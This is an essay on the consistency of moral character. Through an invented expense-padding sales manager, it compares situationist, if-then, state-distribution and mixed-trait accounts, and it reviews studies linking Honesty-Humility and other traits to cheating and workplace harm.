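Most of us see other people in only a few recurring settings, so our observations are not a representative sample of their whole lives. An employer may have seen his clerk handle a thousand overpayments without ever seeing her fill in a tax return. He learns almost nothing new about how she would fill one in from the thousandth overpayment, but he might learn something from a first look at her timesheets.

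Epstein later claimed that enough averaging can produce a correlation of 1, which Vranas finds absurd. I think the claim is true if both averages draw at random from the same wide mix of settings, such as school, parties, home and sport, but everyday observers rarely meet this condition. Acts in different averages will then be about as similar as acts in the same one, so the correlation between the averages will approach 1 as long as people differ at all in their overall honesty. A correlation near 1 still would not make any particular act predictable.

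The variety of the observations therefore matters as well as their number. Suppose acts in any two different settings correlate at .1. The average of one act from each of 25 settings would then correlate at about .27 with a single act in another setting, while the average of unlimited observations at school could reach at most .18.

Vranas also objects to treating inconsistency as mere noise. Averaging repeated measurements of a table with a bad ruler works because the table keeps the same length. Situationists deny that a person has the same level of honesty in every situation, so Epstein cannot assume it in an argument against them. This undermines the analogy, but the formula requires only that the correlations be positive and roughly equal, not that honesty be constant. If the clerk is more honest at the till than on her timesheet, her average across the two is still a fact about her,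 though it describes a mixture of habits and may not correspond to a single inner trait.

Mischel and Peake replied in 1982 that Epstein's results showed only what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Epstein answered in *The stability of confusion* (1983) that real life rarely meets the formula's assumptions, so researchers have to find out by observation what averaging does. Mischel and Peake also pointed out that the classic studies, including Hartshorne and May's, had already averaged behaviour over repeated occasions. This is a good point against the simplest version of Epstein's reply, because if the researchers had already averaged out some of the noise within each kind of situation, more of the remaining inconsistency must lie between situations.

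Vranas also counts the low correlations between Hartshorne and May's overall scores for honesty, cooperation, inhibition and persistence as evidence against Epstein. But these are different traits, and a child can be reliably honest without being persistent. A better test of Epstein's claim would be to split the 23 deception tests behind the honesty score into two sets and correlate children's scores on them. If the average correlation between tests is .26, the formula predicts a correlation of about .79 between two sets of 11. This assumes that the tests all correlate equally with each other, and Hartshorne and May's did not.

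### Tests in everyday life

Epstein's early work dealt mainly with stability over time, so it doesn't settle whether averages of moral conduct in particular are consistent. Meindl, Jayawickreme and colleagues (2015), in *A foundation beam for studying morality from a personological point of view*, examined whether individual differences in moral behaviours and thoughts are consistent. They note in their abstract that relatively little research had looked at the role of personality in moral life, and suggest that lingering scepticism about moral traits may be why.

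In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015) observed moral behaviour directly. John Doris, the second author, had previously argued against global traits. The researchers asked 186 adults to carry a small device that switched on every 9 to 18 minutes and recorded 30 or 50 seconds of sound. Participants knew that researchers would code their daily behaviour but were not told that moral behaviour was of special interest.

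Three coders listened to each recording in which the participant spoke and noted which of 14 behaviours it contained. Seven were positive, such as apologising, showing gratitude and offering help, and seven were negative, such as blaming, criticising and being condescending. People differed a great deal in how often they behaved in these ways. On average, participants criticised someone in 4.6 percent of their recordings, but one person did so in 22.2 percent and ten people never did.

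Two of the three groups wore the device on two separate weekends, so the researchers could compare each person's averages between weekends. They also compared everyone's odd-numbered recordings with their even-numbered ones, much as Epstein had done. As a benchmark, they did the same for morally neutral habits of speech, such as how often people used prepositions. The table gives the average correlation across behaviours, except that the last group's odd-even figures are standardised regression coefficients, which adjust for its members being couples.

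| Group | Moral behaviour, weekend to weekend | Neutral speech, weekend to weekend | Moral behaviour, odd and even recordings | Neutral speech, odd and even recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 women with rheumatoid arthritis, weekends 4 weeks apart | .47 | .26 | .42 | .32 |
| 73 healthy adults in a meditation trial, weekends about 10 weeks apart | .52 | .45 | .71 | .66 |
| 52 women with breast cancer and their partners, one weekend | – | – | .37 | .28 |

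The first group is too small to show much alone. In the second, the correlation between weekends was .84 for apologising and .83 for offering help, but only .05 for showing gratitude and .01 for bragging. An average of .52 therefore doesn't mean that moral behaviour in general is moderately stable.

I would also discount some of the higher figures. In the second group, the three coders agreed poorly about when someone was offering help, with a reliability of .27, yet the scores for helping correlated at .83 across the weekends. Random disagreement between coders should have lowered that correlation. A likely explanation is that the same coders handled both of a participant's weekends, so a coder who counted help generously did so both times. Some of the stability may therefore come from the coders' habits rather than the participants' behaviour. Neutral speech doesn't have this problem because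 a computer program counted it, so moral behaviour compares less favourably with neutral speech than the figures suggest. The result for apologising is more convincing, since the coders' reliability there was .98.

Even if the weekend figures are taken at face value, a single recording would have revealed little. Participants in the second group had about 68 usable recordings per weekend. Working backwards from .52 with the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of only about .016 between two single recordings. If the formula's assumptions hold, even a perfect measure of participants' habits would correlate only about .13 with what they do in a single recording.

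Bollich and colleagues say that they did not directly test consistency across situations. They also can't rule out that people behaved consistently because their surroundings stayed the same. Someone who spends every weekend with a quarrelsome brother may criticise him every weekend and still be pleasant elsewhere. But people partly choose their company, so stable surroundings can themselves reflect personality. The audio recordings could not detect cheating, which Hartshorne and May had studied. It is also doubtful whether some of the 14 behaviours, such as sarcasm and pessimism, are moral failings.

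Phones now make much longer records possible, at least for conduct with no particular moral significance. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* repeats a classic study of consistency within individuals, using 28,692 days of smartphone use by 780 people. Two days of use by the same person were far more alike than two days by different people. A model trained on six days of each person's data could pick the right person out of the 780 in 35.8 percent of cases from how often they opened each app, compared with about 0.13 percent by guessing. This is strong evidence that people have recognisable daily habits, but it does not show that someone who opens the same apps every day is equally honest in each of them.

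To test moral consistency in the same way, researchers would need to record each person's moral behaviour in several settings. Bollich and colleagues suggest using their recorder to compare people's behaviour at home, at work and in social life. Such a study could estimate correlations within and between settings separately, showing how well a record of conduct in one setting predicts conduct in another.

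## What kind of psychological trait could produce such varied conduct?

Nora, an invented sales manager, repays her friends to the penny and tells them when they have undercharged her for dinner. At work, she adds a fictitious taxi ride or meal, usually for about £20, to most of her expense claims. She has done both for years, so her conduct is stable within each setting but inconsistent between them, much as we would expect from Hartshorne and May's results. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed at least four accounts of the kind of trait that could make someone act this way.

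### Separate habits

On Doris's account, Nora has two local traits, honesty about friends' money and dishonesty on expense claims, with no general level of honesty behind them. Doris offers this as a positive theory of character as well as a criticism of global traits. In *Character and Moral Psychology*, their review of Miller's book of the same title, Doris and Spino warn against describing the dispute as one over whether character traits exist. Both sides typically agree that traits exist but disagree about what they are like.

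Local traits easily fit Nora's record. She might have learned from her friends to be careful with money, and learned to pad claims from a colleague who showed her how to fill in the form. But the account doesn't explain why these two habits should go together in one person, and it offers little help with situations that neither habit covers. Doris and Spino also accept that a theory of local traits may not be simple, since a full description of Nora would be a long list.

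### If-then patterns

Mischel's 1968 book started the dispute over traits, but he later developed a theory of personality of his own. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe a person as a network of five kinds of mental unit:

| Kind of unit | What Nora's might be |
|---|---|
| Encodings: how she categorises people, events and herself | A friend's £20 is "Tom's money", while the firm's £20 is part of a budget |
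| Expectancies and beliefs | Nobody will check a claim for a £20 taxi |
| Affects: feelings and bodily reactions | Warmth towards her friends, resentment towards her employer |
| Goals and values | To keep her friends' trust, and to get something back for unpaid overtime |
| Competencies and plans for controlling herself | She can write a plausible claim, and has resolved never to add more than one item |

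Features of a situation activate some of these units, which activate or inhibit others. When Nora opens the expenses form at the end of a long month, she thinks of the overtime, feels resentful, remembers that nobody checks small claims, and adds a taxi ride she never took. The network changes little from day to day, but different situations activate different parts of it. The theory therefore predicts stable *if-then patterns*. For example, if the money belongs to a friend, Nora is scrupulous, but if it belongs to the firm, she pads the claim.

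The "if" has to describe the situation as Nora sees it. Psychologists distinguish the *nominal* features of a situation, such as the place, time and activity an observer would record, from its *psychological* features, which are the ones that matter to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who feels criticised at both the bowling alley and the office, and defends himself the same way both times. An observer who sorted his behaviour by location would miss that feeling criticised prompts it in both places.

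Mischel, Shoda and their colleague Jack Wright looked for such patterns at a residential summer camp. Observers followed children aged 7 to 13 over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. To find situations that mattered to the children, the researchers first asked campers and staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They then chose five situations based on two features that stood out: whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it involved an adult or another child. In one situation, another child teased or threatened the child, and in a second, another child made a friendly approach. In the other three, an adult praised the child, warned the child or imposed a "time out" from group activities.

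Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers scored each child relative to the camp's average in each situation. They then split each child's encounters into two samples, made a five-score profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. That child's two profiles correlated at .89. Another child, whose profiles correlated at .49, was most aggressive in response to friendly approaches and not especially aggressive after warnings.

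These correlations averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. They would average zero if children differed only in their general level of each behavior and the rest was noise. This is good evidence that if-then patterns exist, but weaker evidence about moral character, because prosocial talk, the measure closest to kindness, had the least stable profiles. When the researchers compared only the three unpleasant situations, the correlation for verbal aggression was .48, but the .20 for prosocial talk was not statistically significant. The encyclopedia also describes the camp as a treatment camp, so its children may not have been typical. And because the researchers used the same five situations for everyone, they did not test whether a situation means different things to different children.

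Mischel and Shoda also reanalyzed Peake's observations of conscientiousness in 63 undergraduates. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others. But the stability of their if-then profiles averaged nearly .5, while the stability of the other students' profiles was negligible. This could explain why people feel consistent even though the correlations between situations are so low. Nora may think she never changes, and she would be right in the sense that she always treats her friends one way and her employer another.

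More recently, researchers have tried to separate the situations people meet from how they interpret them. Nora might pad her claims because her job gives her more opportunities, or because she sees an ordinary opportunity differently. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, kept the situation roughly constant for 189 people in six weekly online discussions, and followed 1,596 others through daily life. They measured the "Big Five", a standard set of broad personality traits that includes extraversion and conscientiousness. In both studies, people's behaviour had small to medium associations with how they saw the situation. They conclude that interpretation is a primary driver of these associations. In daily life, though, some associations changed in size or even reversed depending on the company, place or activity. Participants rated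 both the situation and their own behaviour, so a bad mood could have affected both ratings.

### A distribution of moments

In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, William Fleeson treats a trait as a distribution of *states*. A state is how extraverted or conscientious, for example, someone is being at a given moment. In a typical study, participants carry a small device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 several times a day. The ratings show how often each person acts at each level of the trait.

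Fleeson found that the typical person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people's average behaviour differed from one another. Behaviour varied as much as emotion did. Yet people's averages in different weeks typically correlated at around .9.

These findings are compatible because averages over many moments are much more stable than single moments. Bauditz and colleagues report estimates that differences between people account for 18 to 33 percent of the variation in Big Five states. If the true figure is 25 percent, people's states at two random moments correlate at .25. By the Spearman-Brown formula, their averages for two separate weeks, with 35 ratings in each, correlate at .92. The share varies by group and measure. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, differences between people accounted for 54 to 67 percent of the variation in trait-related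 experiences, but 31 to 55 percent of the variation in behaviour.

Suppose Nora truthfully rates the honesty of 50 of her acts. She gives 45 of them a 6 and the other five, all padded expense claims, a 2, for an average of 5.6. A colleague who scores 5 on 20 acts and 6 on 30 has the same average, but his standard deviation is about 0.5 and hers is 1.2. Fleeson notes that people differ reliably in how variable they are, so a profile could usefully include the spread as well as the average.

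Neither number shows that all of Nora's low scores come from expense claims, which is what her employer would most like to know. Her average also depends on how often she files a claim, so it would rise to 6 if she moved to a job with no expenses, even if she hadn't changed. Fleeson's evidence mostly concerns traits like extraversion, and self-ratings would be much less trustworthy for cheating.

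### Mixed traits

Miller would explain both sides of Nora's conduct by one global trait, meaning one that operates in many kinds of situation. The trait is mixed, and its good and bad parts make her behaviour look inconsistent. His "mixed cheating trait" includes dispositions to cheat to avoid failure or embarrassment, and dispositions not to cheat for fear of punishment or for the benefits of following moral rules. Nora might want the extra money, fear getting caught and like to think of herself as honest. With friends, the fear and the self-image easily outweigh the money. With a £20 taxi that nobody will check, she has little to fear, and the sum is small enough that she can still think of herself as honest.

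Miller developed the theory mainly from research on helping. One of his minimal standards for compassion is that a compassionate person, acting in character, will typically try to help at least when the need is obvious and helping takes very little effort. According to Westra, Miller surveys dozens of studies and finds that most people do not help even when helping is only moderately demanding. When they do help, it is often for reasons other than compassion, such as to relieve guilt or embarrassment, to prolong a good mood or escape a bad one, or to look good to themselves and others. Fear of embarrassment can also stop them from helping. Empathy sometimes leads people to help for altruistic reasons, but they feel it too unreliably for it to amount to a virtue.

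Many of these studies had samples that psychologists would now consider too small. Westra thinks this should reduce our confidence in some of the results, but that Miller's survey is broad enough for his overall argument to hold even if quite a few of the studies fail to replicate. That seems reasonable unless journals mostly published studies that found the expected effect, in which case breadth helps much less. The experiments also compare groups of people, whereas a global trait requires the same person to respond to guilt in similar ways at work, at home and among strangers.

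Doris and Spino raise a different problem. The exact mixture of guilt, embarrassment, anger and beliefs that a person has on one occasion may never recur, so behaviour could be as specific to situations as Doris had always claimed. This resembles Webber's objection that there would be far too many local traits. Miller could answer Doris and Spino if the effects of these influences roughly add together. If guilt makes Nora more honest by about the same amount whatever else she feels, and the other influences work the same way, then ten influences require ten estimates instead of one for each of their 1,024 combinations.

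Doris and Spino also doubt that anything could count as acting out of character if Miller is right. They imagine Sara, who has always been helpful in a good mood and unhelpful in a bad one. She starts a new job where she hopes to make friends, and now helps her colleagues even when she is in a bad mood. Miller could add the hope for friends to her mixed trait, and could make a similar addition whatever she does next. This is a serious worry, and the only good answer is to list a person's motives before observing how they act.

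Another of their examples shows that a person can be predictable without being virtuous. Greg needs a rest after every honest act, so he is honest on exactly every other occasion. Anyone who knew this pattern could predict his behaviour, but nobody would call him honest.

### A claim from the running club

Suppose Nora's running club, whose members are all her friends, asks her to book a weekend away and claim back what she spends. An observer would call this an expense claim, while Nora may see it as handling her friends' money.

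| Account | What Nora will do | A finding that would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Local traits | Unclear, because neither habit obviously covers the case. The best guess is whatever most people would do | Honesty in one kind of situation predicts honesty in very different kinds well |
| If-then patterns | Claim honestly if she thinks of the money as her friends', and pad the claim if she thinks of it as an organisation's | How people see a situation, as recorded beforehand, predicts their conduct no better than an observer's labels do |
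| Distribution of states | Probably claim honestly, since 45 of her last 50 acts were honest | People's averages drift from month to month even when their mix of situations stays the same |
| Mixed traits | Claim honestly if someone will check the receipts, but perhaps add a little if nobody will | Guilt or fear of getting caught affects a person in one setting but not in others, or most people meet the minimal standards for compassion whatever their mood |

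The if-then and mixed-trait predictions differ most clearly if Nora sees the money as her friends' and knows that nobody will check. Even then, the predictions depend largely on which units or motives we attribute to her, so we can't derive a prediction from either theory until someone has studied her. We would also have to ask her how she sees the money before we see her claim, because the prediction can't fail if we infer her view from whether she padded the claim.

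The accounts are compatible in other respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the cognitive-affective model leaves open whether people's traits are local or global, so Doris could accept much of it and still argue that most people lack the virtues. A stable distribution of honest and dishonest acts could come from local habits, an if-then network or a mixed trait, so Fleeson's high correlations do not help us choose among the other three accounts.

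### Explaining conduct or summarising it

If Nora's manager asks why she padded a claim, a colleague might answer that she is the sort of person who pads claims. That answer summarises her record and helps predict her next claim, but it does not explain why she does it.

A distribution of states is a summary in this sense. Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later added an explanatory part in their *whole trait theory*. According to the philosophical paper *Against Reductivist Character Realism*, they hold that a trait has two distinct parts: the distribution and the mental processes that cause it, such as a person's goals and interpretations.

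Miller identifies the trait with its causes, so he takes Nora's cheating trait to be a cluster of dispositions to form certain beliefs and desires. He argues that calling someone compassionate does little to explain her kind acts unless we know what her compassion consists of. He also sees no need to suppose that a trait exists in addition to the beliefs and desires that already explain the conduct.

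*Against Reductivist Character Realism* sets out a dilemma for reducing character traits to clusters of dispositions. Someone who reduces honesty this way must explain why a disposition to tell the truth belongs in its cluster and not in the one for compassion. If they answer that telling the truth is part of honesty, the explanation is circular. If they define the cluster without mentioning honesty, there will be counterexamples, either people who fit the definition but aren't honest or honest people who don't fit it.

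The paper mainly criticizes Miller's account of generosity. On his account, a generous person's gifts must have value to the giver, come mainly from an altruistic desire and go beyond what morality demands. Mother Teresa believed that God required her to serve the poor, so she seems to fail the last condition. An imaginary restaurant owner called Sergio often gives to his community, but always in amounts too small to matter to him, so he fails the first. Mrs Jellyby, in Dickens's *Bleak House*, meets all three conditions while her own children go hungry and dirty.

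Miller could answer some of this by saying that the last condition depends on what morality actually demands, not on what Mother Teresa thought it demanded. He also presents his conditions as necessary but not sufficient, so Mrs Jellyby is a problem only for a finished version of the account.

On the paper's alternative view, the trait comes first and explains the finer dispositions. The paper compares a trait to a statue, whose clay corresponds to particular beliefs and desires and whose form corresponds to the goal that organises them. John Cassian, an early Christian writer, described a desert hermit who had already eaten with six visitors that day and was ready to eat again with Cassian. If temperance is the goal of controlling one's appetites, the hermit can pursue it by fasting when alone and by feasting with guests. His conduct would count against his temperance if temperance were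 instead defined by a list of moderate eating habits.

These examples are a bigger problem for definitions of the virtues than for predictive traits. They depend on whether we would call someone generous or temperate, which a predictive profile need not settle. Someone who knew Mrs Jellyby's desires well could predict both her fundraising and the state of her children. But the demand for a principle still applies to mixed traits. Miller needs a reason to count a fear of embarrassment as part of Nora's cheating trait, rather than as a separate trait that affects her cheating and much else.

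The alternative is also closer to reduction than it seems, because a goal is a mental state. If Nora's goal is to be fair to those who are fair to her, Miller can add it to the cluster and give it the largest role. The paper's claim is only that its view fits the existing experiments as well as Miller's does, so those experiments will not settle the matter. In practice, the two views differ in what a researcher would measure. One who followed Miller could ask about beliefs and desires one at a time, while one who rejected the reduction would need to record each act together with the goal behind it.

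The psychologist John Johnson made a more basic complaint about the cognitive-affective model in a 1999 commentary quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing that it merely relabels common sense with jargon. He did not think the model was wrong, but he thought everyone already knew that people act on their desires, beliefs and abilities. Nora's example gives him some support, since we can understand that she thinks of the firm's money as a budget without using the word "encoding".

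The summer camp result is probably the best reply. We can't tell from common sense how stable if-then patterns are, but Mischel and Shoda predicted that the children's profiles would be stable, and they could have been wrong.

This reply is a better defense of the if-then patterns than of the five kinds of mental unit. The researchers could have found the same correlations without any theory of encodings and affects. They also took their situations from how campers and staff already described one another, so the people at the camp used if-then descriptions before the psychologists did.

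To defend the units, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs and goals and show that these predict when each person will be honest. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* cites a step in this direction by McCabe and Fleeson, who found in 2012 that the goals people were pursuing at a given moment predicted 50 to 75 percent of the variation in their personality states. That study did not concern honesty. To apply its approach to Nora, researchers would find out what she was trying to achieve each time she handled someone else's money before comparing her claims with the receipts.

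## Which measured traits predict dishonest and harmful conduct?

To learn who lies, researchers need a situation in which people can gain by lying without being caught, since otherwise they may mostly be measuring the fear of getting caught. But in such a situation, the researchers can't tell who lied either. Psychologists and economists get round this by using games of chance, because they know how many wins to expect if everyone is honest.

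### Counting lies without catching liars

In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die and says whether it showed a target number, such as a four. A "yes" earns a few euros and a "no" earns nothing. The coin-toss task works the same way with heads or tails. Only the participant sees the result, so researchers can't tell whether someone who says "yes" was lucky or lied.

Let *p* be the chance of winning honestly, and *d* the share of people who are prepared to lie, meaning that they would say "yes" whatever they rolled. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, write the share of "yes" answers as

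P(yes) = d + (1 − d)p

People who are prepared to lie always say "yes", which gives the *d*. The others say "yes" only when they win, which gives the (1 − *d*)*p*. Solving for *d* gives

d = (P(yes) − p) / (1 − p)

Thielmann and Hilbig, for example, ran a version in which a quarter of participants should win, and 45 percent of 200 people claimed the €5 prize. The estimated share of people prepared to lie, *d*, is therefore .20 divided by .75, or about 27 percent, which is about 53 of the 200. About 13 of them would have won without lying, which leaves about 40 lies among the 90 claims, but researchers can't identify which claims were lies.

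The estimate is also rough. With only 200 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 36 percent. The formula assumes that nobody who wins says "no", which is reasonable when the money comes from the researchers but less so when it comes from another player.

### What an odds ratio of .53 means

*Honesty-Humility* is a personality dimension covering sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. It is one of six dimensions in the HEXACO model, an alternative to the Big Five. In a common short version of the HEXACO questionnaire, people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with ten statements about this dimension, such as "I would refuse to flatter a boss to get a raise."

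Heck and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from 16 studies, with 5,002 responses, that combined a personality questionnaire with a paid cheating task. They estimated that about 26 percent of people were willing to lie. People with higher Honesty-Humility scores had lower odds of being willing to lie (odds ratio .53, plausible range .47 to .60).

This ratio is per standard deviation, so someone who scores one standard deviation above average (higher than roughly 84 people in 100) has .53 times an average scorer's odds of being prepared to lie. The table applies the ratio to Thielmann and Hilbig's 27 percent, assumed here to be the figure for an average scorer.

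| Honesty-Humility score | Odds of being prepared to lie | Prepared to lie | Expected to say "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | .69 | 41% | 56% |
| Average | .36 | 27% | 45% |
| One standard deviation above average | .19 | 16% | 37% |

The high scorer is therefore about 60 percent as likely as the average scorer to be prepared to lie, not 53 percent. The last column shows why the calculation has to exclude luck. Treating every "yes" as a lie, as many earlier studies did, would give an odds ratio of .72 from these figures and understate how strongly the trait predicts lying.

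The odds ratio can be used to compare people within a group, but not to estimate how much lying to expect from the group. In one of the 16 studies, 26.3 percent of 650 people claimed a €5 prize that 25 percent should have won, so almost nobody lied. In another, 74.2 percent of 472 people claimed 25 cents when half should have won, which puts *d* at about 48 percent. If the odds ratio is the same in both groups, 33 percent of high scorers in the second group were prepared to lie, compared with 3 percent of low scorers in the first. A forecast based on a person's score, without knowing the group, would therefore have been poor.

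Forecasts for individuals are weak even within a group, as are forecasts of single acts. Heck and colleagues estimated each participant's probability of being prepared to lie, and it was below one half for 92.3 percent of them. The best prediction for almost everyone was therefore "honest", although about a quarter were not.

In a meta-analysis of 25 results from 3,073 people, Zettler and colleagues found that the correlation between Honesty-Humility and cheating had a strength of .25 (cited in Schild, Moshagen and colleagues, 2020, *May the odds — or your personality — be in your favor*). That is almost the same as the average correlation of .26 between Hartshorne and May's honesty tests. So ten statements on a questionnaire seem to predict cheating about as well as watching the person in one other tempting situation, and they are much easier to collect.

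### Questions that come close to the answer

Some of these statements are very close to the behaviour they are supposed to predict. In one, people say whether they would steal a million dollars if they could never get caught. Agreeing with it is close to admitting that they would lie about a die roll.

This would make the result less interesting, but still informative. Dishonest people could easily claim to be honest on the questionnaire and then lie for the €5, which would leave their scores unrelated to their lying. It would be more of a problem if a few blunt statements accounted for the whole relationship, because the score would then measure willingness to admit to theft rather than a broader trait.

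Heck and colleagues tested whether the scale was just a disguised question about cheating by splitting it into its four parts. Fairness, which includes the statement about stealing, had an odds ratio of .63. Modesty, which concerns such things as whether people think they deserve special treatment, did about as well at .64, while sincerity had .66 and greed avoidance .67. Each part also improved the prediction when the researchers entered all four together. Each had only two or three statements, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it would be surprising for modesty to predict lies about dice if the scale were only about cheating.

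The link between Honesty-Humility and lying may also arise because people want to act consistently with answers they have just given. But the link was no weaker in the half of the 16 studies where at least two weeks, and sometimes about half a year, passed between the questionnaire and the task. Age and sex also explained little of the link. The odds of lying were about 14 percent lower for each ten years of age, but adjusting for age and sex changed the odds ratio for Honesty-Humility only from .53 to .56.

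### Traits that add nothing

None of the other five HEXACO dimensions clearly predicted cheating. Big Five Agreeableness did, with an odds ratio of .75, but the ratio rose to .97 once Heck and colleagues controlled for Honesty-Humility. Agreeable people cheated less only to the extent that they also scored high on Honesty-Humility.

The researchers also tested two predictions from the psychologists who developed the HEXACO model, and the data counted against both. These psychologists had suggested that greedy people would be more likely to break rules if they were also impulsive, and less likely if they were also anxious. Anxiety may have made no difference because participants knew that nobody could expose them.

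In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) tested scales that earlier research had neglected or left unsettled. They gave 1,916 people two chances to cheat for money, about five weeks apart, and registered their hypotheses before analysing the data.

| Scales | Relation to cheating |
|---|---|
| Lie scales and impression management | None |
| Self-control and impulsivity | None |
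| Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism | Consistent, but almost entirely because of what the four share |
| Six versions of Big Five Agreeableness | Some versions, but none added anything to Honesty-Humility |

The result for lie scales is the most awkward for practitioners. These scales contain flattering claims that are true of almost no one, such as never having been late, and people who make many of them are assumed to be misrepresenting themselves. If such people lie for money no more often than others, a high score is a bad reason to call someone dishonest.

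Hilbig and colleagues found that some Agreeableness scales predicted cheating and others did not, so a profile that describes someone as agreeable is of little use for predicting cheating unless it names the test. Adding Honesty-Humility improved the prediction whichever Agreeableness scale they used.

### When a lie is easy to believe

Schild and colleagues measured the trait and also varied the situation. In their second study, 1,595 people filled in the questionnaire and two days later tossed a coin 15 times in private. Some could claim a 75-cent bonus if they got at least 12 heads, which happens by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Others needed at least 7 heads, which happens about 70 percent of the time. The researchers told everyone the odds.

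| | Hard to win honestly | Easy to win honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half on Honesty-Humility | 32% prepared to lie | 68% prepared to lie |
| Upper half on Honesty-Humility | 19% prepared to lie | 37% prepared to lie |

People lied more when they were likely to win anyway, perhaps because their claims would not seem suspicious. But those who needed 7 heads could also get by with a smaller lie, so the researchers ran a third study that kept the size of the lie constant by asking people whether a random string of letters matched the one they had picked. The share willing to lie still doubled, from 20 to 40 percent, when the chance of a match rose from 2 to 50 percent. Heck and colleagues had found no clear effect of the chance of winning, but it was the same in most of their studies.

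In the coin study, the situation mattered about as much as the trait. People who scored in the upper half on the trait and faced an easy win were slightly more likely to be willing to lie than people who scored in the lower half and faced a hard one. But lower scorers lied more in both conditions, and the researchers found no good evidence that the trait mattered more in either one. This resembles the example of the four shop clerks and their manager, except that each participant faced only one of the two conditions.

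All these prizes are small, but Heck and colleagues cite two studies in which much larger stakes hardly changed the share of people who cheated, so prize size may not be the main limitation. A bigger difference from ordinary life is that participants lie once, to researchers they will never meet, and cannot be punished. Lying to a friend, or falsifying accounts every month, could depend on different traits.

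### Three months of conduct at work

Cohen and colleagues studied conduct that affects other people, following 1,020 American employees in 2011 and another 494 in early 2012. Participants first filled in a long set of personality questionnaires. Each week for 12 weeks, they then reported how often in the past week they had done each of 32 harmful things, such as being rude to a customer, and 20 helpful things, such as listening to a colleague's problems. The researchers also asked participants' coworkers to report the same acts over the past month, and 215 replied in the first study and 126 in the second.

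One of the questionnaires measured *guilt proneness*, the tendency to feel bad about one's own wrongdoing even if nobody knows about it. In a typical question, people imagine that they received too much change at a shop and kept it because the clerk didn't notice, then rate how likely they would be to feel uncomfortable. Since the scenario already has them keeping the money, the question measures how they feel about a wrong act, not how often they commit one.

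The table gives Kendall correlations between some of the measures and conduct, for both studies combined. A Kendall correlation compares people in pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of −.22 means that the person with the higher score did less harm in 61 out of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

| Measure | Harmful acts, own report | Harmful acts, coworker's report | Helpful acts, own report | Helpful acts, coworker's report |
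|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control (second study only) | −.31 | −.26 | .08 | .17 |
| Machiavellianism (second study only) | .25 | .21 | −.12 | −.20 |
| Honesty-Humility | −.22 | −.17 | .06 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | −.22 | −.13 | .09 | .23 |
| Guilt proneness | −.17 | −.19 | .11 | .22 |
| Empathic concern | −.18 | −.19 | .09 | .19 |
| Moral reasoning | −.03 | .00 | .04 | .09 |
| Emotionality | .04 | .06 | .00 | −.04 |

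The coworkers' reports matter most because they avoid a problem with self-reports. When people report both their own traits and their own conduct, those who like to look good can overstate their good traits and understate their harmful acts, which creates a false correlation. Most of the correlations between traits and harmful acts remain when coworkers report the acts, and those for guilt proneness and empathic concern are no weaker. Cohen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Berry and colleagues, in which people's own reports of harmful acts at work agreed moderately to strongly with other people's reports, and both correlated with much the same traits.

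The coworkers who reported were still probably mostly people on good terms with the participant, because participants chose which coworker to name and only about half of those the researchers could contact replied. The correlations for helpful acts are also higher in coworkers' reports than in participants' own. Some of this gap could arise because a report covering a month is steadier than one covering a week, but coworkers who like a participant may also remember more helpful acts than occurred.

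To see how large the differences were, the researchers grouped participants with similar questionnaire scores and labelled the three groups low, average and high in moral character. The labels refer only to these scores. The next table compares the number of acts in the low and high groups with the number in the average group, after adjusting for age, income, type of employer and other background factors. It converts the published coefficients, which are on a logarithmic scale, into ratios.

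| Group and source | Harmful acts, first study | Harmful acts, second study | Helpful acts, first study | Helpful acts, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low group, own report | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.9* | 1.0* |
| Low group, coworker's report | 2.1* | 9.7 | 0.7 | 0.8* |
| High group, own report | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1* | 1.3 |
| High group, coworker's report | 0.7* | 1.3* | 1.4 | 1.5 |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

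By their own account, members of the low group did five to seven times as much harm as members of the high group. The differences in helping are far smaller. The ratio of 9.7 is imprecise because it comes from only 117 participants with coworker reports, and anything from about 4 to 26 would fit the data. Coworkers saw so few harmful acts that a handful of incidents could change the ratio a lot. Members of the low group admitted to more harmful acts in their first week than their coworkers noticed in a month.

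Coworkers' reports of harmful acts did not differ between the high and average groups. This may be because the average group already did so little harm in public that the high group could hardly do less. An employer who relied on what colleagues see could perhaps identify the worst fifth or so of staff, but probably not the best.

### Measures that told little

Two of the 22 measures in these studies had almost no relation to harmful conduct. One was Emotionality, the HEXACO dimension that covers anxiety and sentimentality. The other was a test of moral reasoning built on dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Many psychologists had treated this kind of reasoning as central to moral development. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such reasoning matters only in hard cases, because few people need sophisticated reasoning to see that they should not insult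 a customer.

Moral relativism, the wish to appear moral to others, and how similar people felt to their future selves also did little to separate the low group from the high group. These measures could still predict conduct, because the researchers formed the groups from the questionnaires alone. A measure therefore separates the groups if it correlates with the other questionnaires, whether or not it correlates with conduct. Feeling similar to one's future self correlated at −.17 with self-reported harm and −.16 with coworkers' reports, almost as strongly as guilt proneness, even though it was measured by a single choice among pictures of two overlapping circles.

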